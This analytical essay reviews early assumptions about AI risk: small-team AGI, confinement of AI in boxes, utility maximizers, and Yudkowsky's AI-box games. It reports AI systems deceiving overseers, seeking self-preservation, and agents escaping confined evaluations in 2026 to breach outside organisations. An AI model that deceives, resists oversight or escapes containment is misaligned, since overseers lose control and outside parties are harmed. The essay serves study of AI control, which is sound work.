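# Early strategic assumptions about AI risk that were later dropped or revised

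## The early picture of AI risk and how to test a dropped assumption

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of writers tried to work out how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might become dangerous and what anyone could do about it. They focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Nobody knew how to build one, so the writers reasoned from assumptions, six of which shaped their strategy. They assumed that a small team would build AGI and that, if the result looked dangerous, the team could fall back on confinement, or boxing, which means keeping a system cut off from the outside world except through narrow, watched channels. They expected an advanced AI to be a utility maximizer, an agent that pushes one measure of success as far as it will go. They thought alignment, the work of making an AI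 system try to do what its designers or users intend, had to be done before anyone built the system. They also assumed that safety would put a developer at a heavy disadvantage against competitors and that the public would not care about the risk.

Most people in the field no longer hold these views in their original form. No one person ever held all six.

### From Good to *Superintelligence*

The oldest part of the picture comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of a machine far more intelligent than any person. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability that comes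 from AI systems improving AI systems. He attached one condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but did not dwell on it.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and counted the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results. His word for the event, the Singularity, caught on, and in 2000 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the institute first meant to build safe advanced AI itself and turned only later to the safety problems that advanced AI would pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded a second centre, the Future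 of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of the period and brought them to a wider audience. The title refers to an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI risk was still a niche concern when the book came out, according to Works in Progress' *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022).

Bostrom treated a superintelligence as an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. If it must choose between a sure outcome it values at 4 and an even chance of outcomes it values at 10 and 0, it gambles, because the gamble averages 5. The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to behave like this is the coherence argument. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and keep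 trading in a circle until its money is gone. According to the argument, agents clever enough to avoid such sure losses will act like maximizers.

This leads easily to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Burden et al. retell Bostrom's example of a machine tasked with making as many paperclips as possible. The machine has reason to turn the Earth into a factory and to stop its overseers from interfering, though nobody gave it either aim. It is misaligned, meaning it does not try to do what its designers intended.

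### The Singularity Institute's case in 2010

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summarized the institute's case in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They began by saying they suspected that AI research lacked new insight into software, and that the faster chips Moore's Law (the steady growth of computing power) would bring would not supply it.

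Yudkowsky and colleagues then considered how fast an intelligence explosion would run. Each improvement makes AI systems better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements come first and returns diminish. They admitted that the net rate is hard to estimate but expected it to be high, partly because hardware might accumulate before the software existed, letting whoever finally had the software run many fast copies at once. The first AI with humanlike ability at AI research might therefore reach superintelligence before researchers and policymakers had safety measures ready. A sudden jump in capability like this, as opposed to many small visible steps, is called a discontinuity.

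An AI could be dangerous without malice, because many AIs would tend to maximize some goal, and people depend on resources that a maximizer could put to other uses. An unsafe AI might even pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. The institute proposed "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, even where nobody can guarantee the outcome. For example, nobody can tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

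| Assumption | In the 2010 paper | Nearest passage |
|---|---|---|
| A small team builds AGI | Implied | AI needs new insight more than it needs hardware |
| Confinement is a fallback | Absent | None |
| Advanced AI is a utility maximizer | Stated, for "many AIs" | Many AIs tend toward maximizing some goal |
| Alignment comes before building | Implied | Superintelligence may arrive before safety measures do |
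| Safety is a handicap | Stated | The competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win an arms race |
| The public will not care | Not stated | Success requires that society understand and respond to evidence |

Yudkowsky and colleagues only imply that a small team could build AGI, since a handful of people might have the idea that is missing. They did not write that they would build AGI themselves. They called the institute too small even for all the research it wanted done, and hoped to seed work elsewhere. That alignment had to come first is also an inference, and their statement that it will be easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI gets closer counts against it. They wrote about what society would need to do, but not about whether they expected the public to do it.

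### How the assumptions supported each other

If AGI depends on a single insight, a few people with little money can build it, and outsiders may not notice that they are close. Yudkowsky defended the single-insight view against the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. If the finished system then improves suddenly, its makers lose control of it before they can correct it, so they must solve alignment before they build it. A roughly correct goal is not enough if the system is a maximizer, because an agent that pushes one measure to the limit can turn a small error in the goal into a very large error in the result.

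Competition made all of this more urgent. Working carefully takes time, so a careful team needs a lead over careless ones. Later writers used the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. Confinement was the closest thing to a second try, because it let people examine the system before it could act. If neither the public nor governments would respond, the outcome depended on whoever built the system.

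The links are looser than they look, since a rich company can also have an insight, and the writers did not all accept them. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in answer to Eric Drexler, who believed that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use a superhuman machine's results safely. Vinge was as pessimistic as anyone about the trade-off between safety and ability. He thought that rules strict enough to make such a machine safe would also make it less able, and that competition would favour the dangerous version. He based his forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, though he expected the software to take many false starts. Good hoped that the machine would be docile. Because the early picture combines different writers' views, refuting one writer's version may leave another's untouched.

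### Two earlier audits

Two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute had already re-examined the case for AI risk. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) identified three features of the argument in *Superintelligence*: a focus on alignment, the assumption of a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He then examined how much of the argument depended on the discontinuity. Without it, a single system has trouble gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, people can work on alignment by trial and error, and a system that means to deceive its makers would probably have clumsier predecessors that tried and got caught.

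Adamczewski found that by 2019, prominent arguments had dropped one or more of the three features. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still treated alignment as the source of the danger but didn't assume the jump. They argued that if people deploy misaligned systems throughout the economy, human values may gradually lose influence over the future. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding values. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones.

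One reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out that the early worry about keeping an AI's values stable while it modifies itself is unrelated to sudden growth, whereas the supposedly newer worry about arms races depends on people expecting such growth. Another thought that many people who prepare for sudden growth consider it less likely than not.

People need a way to measure a "jump" before they can dispute how likely one is. AI Impacts measures it in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by how many years of progress at the earlier rate an advance delivers at once. By that measure, chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a reply to claims like Adamczewski's, distinguishes a true jump from fast but continuous progress. The two are easy to confuse, and fast continuous progress could leave people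 almost as little time as a jump would.

The second audit is an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), in which Garfinkel raised three objections. The first was to a scenario he called the "brain in a box", in which AI changes the world rather little until, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears with roughly human abilities across the board. Writers had argued at length about what would follow such an event but had hardly argued that it would happen, and Garfinkel could recall nothing in *Superintelligence* that directly weighed it against gradual progress. He put the probability of a very large jump below 10%, which he called a somewhat made-up number.

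Gradual progress would give people warnings. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers noticed this crude deception. His expectation that minor failures will come before serious ones also underlies iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, watching how it fails in use, and correcting the next one.

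He also objected to treating capability and goals as separate projects, with a deadline for the work on goals. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers train a model by rewarding outputs or actions that score well. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust may rip open the cushions and throw out dusty valuables. It will not be a good cleaner until its developers find some way to convey what people want from a clean house, so part of the work on goals has to happen alongside the work on capability. Garfinkel's remaining objection was to inferring danger from how many of the possible designs are dangerous. Engineers do not build aeroplanes with open windows, even though most ways of arranging the windows leave at least one open.

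Garfinkel's estimate of the risk of existential accidents fell roughly tenfold, but he did not conclude that the danger was unreal. He compared the classic case to a published proof with a doubtful premise and some missing steps, where the theorem may still be true. Some people had told him that he gave too little weight to arguments merely because nobody had written them up. The complaint has some force, because his low probability for a sudden jump reflects how little its defenders had published as well as the usual continuity of technology.

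He also noted that some people expect the jump based on the opposite premise. They hold that computing power drives progress, that some amount of it is enough for AGI, and that this amount is not far off. If so, the assumption of a small team could be dropped and the assumption of a jump kept. None of Garfinkel's three objections concerns confinement, what must be given up for safety, or the public, so those assumptions need to be examined separately.

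### Refuted, bypassed or inconvenient

If people in a field keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it, they should explain why the reasons changed. Evidence may have refuted the old assumption. Events may have made it irrelevant, so that people stopped acting on it without settling whether it was true. Or people may have given it up because it was inconvenient.

Suppose a haulage firm assumes that an old bridge cannot carry its lorries. The firm could drop that assumption because a proper load test refutes it, because a new motorway means its drivers no longer use the bridge, or because the manager tires of paying for the detour and decides that the bridge is probably fine. Only the load test provides evidence about the bridge's strength. The same distinction matters to anyone who writes a safety case for an AI system, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system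 is safe enough for a stated use, because the fact that people no longer worry about a risk is not evidence that the system is safe.

It also matters whether the reasons against an assumption were available when people adopted it. One example is the premise that AI lacked insight rather than hardware. Good had expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" in 1965, and Vinge had based his forecast on hardware. According to Burden et al., training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, had doubled about every two years since 1960. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves listed enormous datasets, hardware for computation-hungry algorithms and rising industry spending among the advantages of their time over the 1950s. So there were grounds for doubt in 2010. But they also reported that the predominant view in the AI field was that software was the bottleneck, so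 if they were wrong about that, most experts were too.

Evidence can count against an assumption and still leave it quite probable. For example, someone might give a sudden jump to AGI a probability of 60%, then see AI improve in steady, visible steps for ten years. Such a decade might have, say, a 90% chance of happening if no jump is coming and a 45% chance if one is, since a jump can follow steady progress. The probability of seeing such a decade with no jump coming is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability of seeing it with a jump coming is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. The new probability of a jump is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.36), or about 43%, even though the decade was twice as likely without a jump coming as with one.

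Lowering the probability of a jump from 60% to 10% takes evidence that is 13.5 times as likely if there is no jump as if there is one. No finite amount of evidence can lower it to zero. Gizmodo reports that Good, who thought about probability this way, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from new data. Whether a 43% or 10% chance is worth preparing for depends on how much harm a jump would do and how many resources the preparation would take.

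## Confining the AI: a fallback criticised from 1993 and bypassed by connected products

Confinement looked like a natural fallback because it did not seem to require solving alignment. If a team has built a powerful system and cannot tell what it is trying to do, the team can keep it on a computer with no network connection, type in questions and read the answers. The team also seems to lose little by waiting, since it can release the system later but cannot undo a release. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, examined a popular version of the idea, an "Oracle AI" that answers questions and never acts. Such a system looks safer than one that carries out its owner's wishes, although its answers might themselves be dangerous.

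### Chalmers and Bostrom on the box

The philosopher David Chalmers was hopeful about confinement at first. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, describes a plan to let AI evolve inside a simulated world that people create and monitor. Chalmers thought this was the most plausible and the safest route to superintelligence. One of his rules was "no red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that lets people leave their simulated world.

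By the time he published the argument in 2010, Chalmers no longer thought the ideal attainable. People learn nothing from a simulation they cannot observe, and observing it lets information out. A system that can talk to its makers can promise to cure diseases if they release it, and one that understands human psychology well enough can work out what would persuade them. He therefore also wanted to keep information from getting in, which ruled out conversation and human texts. Today's language models fail that condition from the start because they learn from huge amounts of human writing.

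Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its virtual world almost certainly would. He still recommended keeping early systems in virtual worlds, where people could probably study them for a while before giving them any control over the real world, and could slow down or isolate the ones they didn't like.

Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence* was similar. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the book as dividing methods of control into those that give a system suitable goals and those that limit what it can do. The limits include boxing, running the system on poor hardware, and setting tripwires that shut it down. According to IEET's account of the book's boxing methods, Bostrom thought a computer without a network connection might still send radio signals by moving electrons around in its own processor. Its keepers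 might therefore need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

He did not expect confinement to last. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as accepting that limits could help in the initial stages, but not that they would hold a superintelligence "forever, or even for a short time". *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, adds that a box only stalls the system inside it, while someone less careful may build an unconfined system that overtakes it.

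Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom believed that a box could hold a superintelligence permanently. Drexler had been more confident, as had some of the people Yudkowsky argued with online.

### Yudkowsky's AI-box games

Their exchanges followed a pattern that Yudkowsky set out as a short dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), where he announced the first games. One person proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the programmers. The other answers that an AI smarter than people would talk the programmers into releasing it. The first person cannot imagine any words that would persuade them, since a programmer can always say no. Yudkowsky offered to test the disagreement by playing the AI himself.

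The two players talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and the gatekeeper must accept that it works. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down only after the second game. The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the later rules for the AI player in both.

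Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, promising them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. Both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three more games, played after people began offering him sums such as $5,000 if he could persuade them. These gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of dollars by releasing him. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

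Nobody outside the games knows how he did it. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky explained that readers of a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have worked on them, and that without one they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He later said only that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

Five games are too few to estimate the chance of a release precisely. If every game had the same chance and no game affected another, three releases in five would give a 95% confidence interval of 14.7% to 94.7%. At the lower limit, three or more releases would happen in only 2.5% of five-game sets, and three or fewer would be just as rare at the upper limit.

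Even this wide interval understates the uncertainty, because the games were not alike and Yudkowsky chose the players. He said he would play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. He relaxed this policy for the three later gatekeepers, who seemed to him merely curious, and checked that they could afford to lose. He won both small-stakes games and one of the three large-stakes games, and he decided when to stop after seeing the outcomes. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

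However, the games were a reply to people who said that no words could move them, and a single release is enough to refute a claim that strong. Russell and McFadzean had been sure of themselves and were wrong. It is much harder to say how a real gatekeeper would fare against a real superintelligence. In the comments on a later player's report, Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, one reader objected that a gatekeeper in the game knows that nothing dangerous will get out. Datawitch agreed that the stakes were lower but pointed out that the challenge was also much easier, because a gatekeeper has to last only two hours against an ordinary human who can't escape in any other way.

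The secrecy is a bigger problem. Another commenter suggested that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or might have pretended to give in so that others would take the danger seriously. Nobody can rule out either possibility without a transcript. The commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the logs and answer a few such questions in public, which would have kept the method secret and made the games much better evidence.

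Later reports from other players do little to narrow the interval, because people choose which games to report. Tuxedage claimed two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and called winning far easier than most people assume. One of Datawitch's commenters had won as gatekeeper, thought the result predictable, and wondered how many others had done the same without mentioning it.

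The rules also allowed only one gatekeeper, who could not consult friends or a committee. Yudkowsky suggested committees as a variant for future games but said he did not have time to run anything so complicated. An AI developer could take the obvious precaution of requiring more than one employee to release a system, as banks do for opening a vault.

### A safe box is not much use

The objection that did most to discredit confinement was that any channel that makes a system useful also gives it a way to affect the world. A system in a Faraday cage with no way to communicate is harmless but useless. This objection would hold even if gatekeepers were incorruptible.

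Designers can try to severely limit what a confined AI can communicate. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let the system answer only yes or no, which would make it hard for the system to persuade anyone. Suppose that researchers use such a system to design a medicine made of a small protein with 100 amino acids. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, and picking one out of 20 takes about 4.3 yes/no answers, so the whole design takes about 430. The restriction protects the researchers from persuasion but not from a bad design, because the system still chose the molecule. They must either trust the system or test the molecule as carefully as they would test one from a hostile stranger.

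The dilemma is less severe where people can check an answer more easily than they can find it. A simple computer program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so mathematicians could safely use many proofs from a system they did not trust. Advice on running a company or a war is much harder to check. Confined systems can therefore still be useful, but for most of the things people want from AI, confinement postpones the decision about whether to trust the system.

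It also explains why the fallback would be hard to stick to. A company that has spent heavily on a system wants to sell what the system can do, and each request to widen the channel will look reasonable. If a competitor is about to release a similar system, waiting puts the company at a disadvantage.

### The proof that perfect containment is uncomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to show that perfect containment is impossible in principle. They started from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can answer this question for every program and input.

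No safety checker can always correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. If one existed, it could be used to find out whether any program T finishes on an input I. We could build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program would be harmful if and only if T finishes, so checking it for harm would settle whether T finishes, which Turing proved impossible to determine for all programs and inputs.

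Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that the state of the world can supply it with any input. Under these assumptions, no single procedure can decide in every case whether the machine will do harm.

By their definition, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A box that never opens does not qualify, because it also stops the machine from acting when there is no reason to predict harm. The theorem concerns the decision to open the box, so it is related to the usefulness dilemma. It does not show that a superintelligence can break out of a sealed box.

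The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but a developer needs to know about one program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point. For example, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The response also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to.

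A checker can also avoid the theorem by searching for a proof of safety for a fixed time and rejecting any program for which it doesn't find one, though it will reject many harmless programs. Time limits help too, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it finishes within a million steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that people settle for approximate solutions to other uncomputable problems, and that in the best case the error rate for containment could be arbitrarily small, though never zero. The preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), lacks that passage and calls containment impossible where the published abstract has "total containment". The public heard a stronger claim from the press release, which was headed *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

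If the argument settled practical cases, it would also count against using ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an application on a phone won't set off a nuclear war, and people sensibly open applications anyway. The theorem also doesn't favour alignment over confinement. A result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, which includes whether they are aligned as well as whether they harm people.

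Even so, real systems are not easy to check. CSER's researchers warned that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle. Their reassuring examples come from software that engineers write so that others can verify it, whereas developers train a large neural network and then have trouble explaining what it does. That difficulty, which doesn't depend on Turing's theorem, is a good reason to doubt that a developer could certify a modern AI system as harmless before letting it out.

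### Connected products and the incidents of 2026

Developers connected AI products to the internet without ever settling whether a box could work. As Datawitch remarked, "in real life, we don't even try to use AI boxes". OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and began to connect it to the web in March 2023. Other companies did much the same, and later products could send messages, run software and use third-party websites on a customer's behalf.

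One of the commenters on that report called the assumption behind the game a little silly in retrospect. Its designers had pictured a team that would hesitate to release its AI without some proof of safety. A company would instead connect the system to the internet, and then to everyone's email and calendars, because it has to pay for the research. This adds a commercial motive to the usefulness dilemma. The dilemma was also easier to ignore in 2023, when the systems were far from superintelligent and few people thought that a chatbot with a search engine could do catastrophic harm.

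The gatekeeper's role survived in part. Another commenter noted that people at the leading companies still read a new model's output and decide whether to approve its release. The commenter thought many of them were overconfident that nothing could persuade them to approve the wrong model. Developers also kept using confinement for tests, especially of hacking ability, but it failed several times in 2026.

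- **July, OpenAI.** Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.
- **April to September, Anthropic.** On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.
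- **September, OpenAI.** On 20 September an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

These incidents are better evidence about confinement than the AI-box games because they involved real AI systems and real restrictions. They show that confinement can fail well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and without the extraordinary persuasion Yudkowsky had in mind. In Anthropic's case, the company had misconfigured the tests, an ordinary kind of mistake that the early debate paid little attention to. The incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because developers don't publish how many tests stayed within their limits. Failures in misconfigured tests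 are also weak evidence about whether properly configured ones would contain an AI.

### A sole guarantee and one safeguard among several

People were right to drop confinement as a sole guarantee. It would have had to hold a system much cleverer than its keepers until alignment was solved, even while the keepers used its output. The usefulness dilemma is a strong reason to doubt that this is possible, and competition makes it unlikely that developers would keep the system confined. Neither reason depends on anything learned after 2014. Vinge had rejected confinement in 1993, and Chalmers had stated the dilemma by 2010. The 2002 games added only a vivid counterexample to some people's confidence, and the theorem came too late and was too limited to matter much.

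The case for dropping confinement as one safeguard among several is much weaker. To use invented figures, if a model has a 5% chance of attempting something seriously harmful during a test, and confinement would stop four out of five such attempts, it cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, which is well worth having. The benefit shrinks as models improve, because a model that is better at causing harm may also be better at escaping. Confinement could even increase the risk if developers trust it enough to run riskier tests. But neither the dilemma nor the theorem helps determine whether confinement could stop four out of five attempts by a given model, and Chalmers and Bostrom both thought that limits could help with early systems.

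One of Datawitch's commenters compared the problem to fire safety. Builders put electrical junctions in boxes, divide large buildings into concrete compartments and leave gaps between buildings. They assume that people will be careless and fires will start, so they don't rely on any single barrier. A safety case can likewise treat containment as one barrier with a known strength.

For ordinary products, developers gave up even this partial use of confinement because customers valued connected systems more. They still used confinement for their most dangerous work but had not tested the confinement well enough, and the incidents of 2026 happened in those confined settings.

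## The plan for a small team to build AGI, 2000–2013

Confinement could at best give people time to build a system that was safe to release. Yudkowsky expected a small group to build it, and for some years he intended that group to be his own. He thought that AGI required only a few more insights and that ordinary computers were already powerful enough to run it, or soon would be, so a handful of gifted people could build it before any government or large company did.

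### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) gives the most detailed early version of the plan. In his default scenario, a single "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, would become superintelligent within weeks or hours. It would soon develop nanotechnology, which would give it nearly absolute physical power. He thought a friendly superintelligence would probably act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system, stopping people from harming one another and otherwise leaving them alone.

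Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew how much computing power AGI would take, and that the answer probably depended on how clever the researchers were. He pictured the intelligence needed to build AGI as a line far above human level that slowly falls as computers get faster. Below the line is a row of peaks, one for each of the best AI projects, and AGI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. The cleverest project would therefore build AGI first, though he allowed that funding and luck might matter too.

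Yudkowsky argued that once AGI became feasible, the skill needed to build it would keep falling as computing power grew. With enough computing power, any good hacker could build AGI, and eventually someone might build it by accident. But faster computers would not obviously make a benevolent system easier to design, so waiting would only let less capable people into the race. He concluded that a careful project should build Friendly AI soon after AGI became feasible. He expected the work on friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest, so a careful team need not fall far behind.

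This plan left governments with little to do. Yudkowsky doubted that any law could guarantee a friendly AI, because an inspector can check that a program has a required feature but not that its programmers understood the reasons for it. He trusted the brightest researchers more than a committee, and he expected them to run the most advanced projects anyway. He thought a ban would fail because computers would keep improving, leaving AGI to states that ignored the ban, then to smaller factions, and finally to "a lone hacker in a basement".

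He instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology one wanted to arrive first and speeding it up. So the institute had started its own Friendly AI project and was trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas. A few people could begin this strategy at once, whereas a ban does no good without a great deal of political power.

### Hanson's case for shared progress

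Hanson challenged the idea that one project could leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a fast intelligence explosion in one place.

In the live debate, Yudkowsky described a team, much like the AGI projects of the time, that would find some new deep insights, combine them with published ones, and work in its basement until it had an AI that could reprogram itself. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, reports that he thought AGI was "about ten" insights away, and that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

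Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain. It is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have taken over the planet. He attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, which suggested that a modest change in design could produce an enormous gain in ability. He also expected the gains to stay with the project that made them. The AI systems he saw at conferences had such different designs that he could hardly imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned, let alone improvements to their code.

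Hanson answered by pointing to the history of technology, particularly the work of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought that if a small group with the right insights could ever pull far ahead of the rest of the world, this one should have. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

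Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team lacked recursion, meaning that too little of what it produced went back into making the team more capable. An AI that improves its own code becomes a better programmer, but designing a better mouse doesn't give the designer a better brain. This is a fair answer about Engelbart, but it also means that no earlier technology is a close precedent, which weakens Hanson's evidence and leaves Yudkowsky with very little of his own.

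Hanson argued more generally that one competitor is more likely to pull far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices and each win makes the next one easier, and less likely to if information leaks and competitors share standards and buy from one another. Edinburgh, for example, gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed a large economy around it and did not take over the world. Hanson still granted that Yudkowsky might be right, though he put the chance low, and he was glad that someone was working on it.

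The reviewer compared Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views with what had happened since and gave Hanson a slight overall lead. AI developers have largely settled on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images. That is much closer to Hanson's picture of shared progress. The reviewer also preferred Hanson's view of computing power. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand. Hanson had considered it a promising route to AI, but modern systems do without it. Yudkowsky was also right to expect AI before computer copies of human brains.

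Some commenters disputed the scoring. One pointed out that two language models still can't easily share what they know, except by training on each other's output, and another thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for expecting AI to be general and to come fairly soon. A larger problem is that the developments the reviewer scored came from people improving AI, while Yudkowsky's central claim was about what happens when an AI improves itself. Those developments are stronger evidence against his basement team than against a sudden jump by a large company.

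### How far MIRI meant to build AGI itself

If the outcome depends on a few people, the obvious strategy is to find them, train them and give them time to think. The institute's 2011 plan was to solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attract people and money through its conferences and the website LessWrong, and run itself better. In 2013 it cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research. That year Yudkowsky said he had little hope of influencing some unrelated AGI project decades later.

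These details come from an AI-generated history that a commenter posted under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), an essay by the cryptographer Wei Dai. In the essay, Dai argues that MIRI was still planning to build a world-altering Friendly AI around 2013, and that this was a bad plan even given what people knew then. He had been arguing with Yudkowsky about it since 2004.

Habryka, a commenter who had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, did not recognise this as MIRI's plan. As he remembered it, MIRI was trying to make technical progress on alignment, build a large public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He objected especially to Wei Dai's original wording, which described MIRI as building an AI "to take over the world", and Wei Dai changed it.

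Much of this disagreement arises because Habryka got to know MIRI after the period Wei Dai had in mind. The older evidence mostly supports Wei Dai. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the institute had launched a Friendly AI project. In 2006, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the institute asked on its website for money to create a self-improving AI. In a video from 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build Friendly AI and that "someone" was the institute. Even in 2013, a MIRI publication noted that he usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" building it. After rereading some of the old discussions, Habryka came to think that people really had argued for building it.

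Some people at the institute may not have shared Yudkowsky's intention. By 2010 the institute considered itself too small even to do all the research it wanted done, and in 2013 it changed its formal mission so that it would build an AGI only if that proved necessary.

By about 2015 Yudkowsky was describing a more limited system that would carry out one large task to prevent a disaster. The commenter jessicata recalled people at MIRI discussing an AI that would melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI, but was unsure whether they expected to build it themselves. Habryka saw an enormous difference between planning to do this and publishing advice for whoever was going to build AGI anyway.

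### Was it a bad plan even then?

Wei Dai thinks the plan was a mistake even if alignment was easy, partly because it brought competitors into the race. His example is DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded in 2010. Legg had come across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky had introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel.

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that this ran two decisions together, though he called his reply 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people without trying to build anything, or tried to build Friendly AI without giving talks. Byrnes guessed that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail to build powerful AI, so they were hardly racing against it. Wei Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to do more to publicise the dangers, which might also have attracted competitors.

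Byrnes has the stronger argument, since the DeepMind story shows the effect of Yudkowsky's talks and contacts rather than of his plan. But the two are partly connected, because Yudkowsky wanted to build AGI first on the grounds that whoever did so would shape the future, and anyone he convinced of that had a reason to race.

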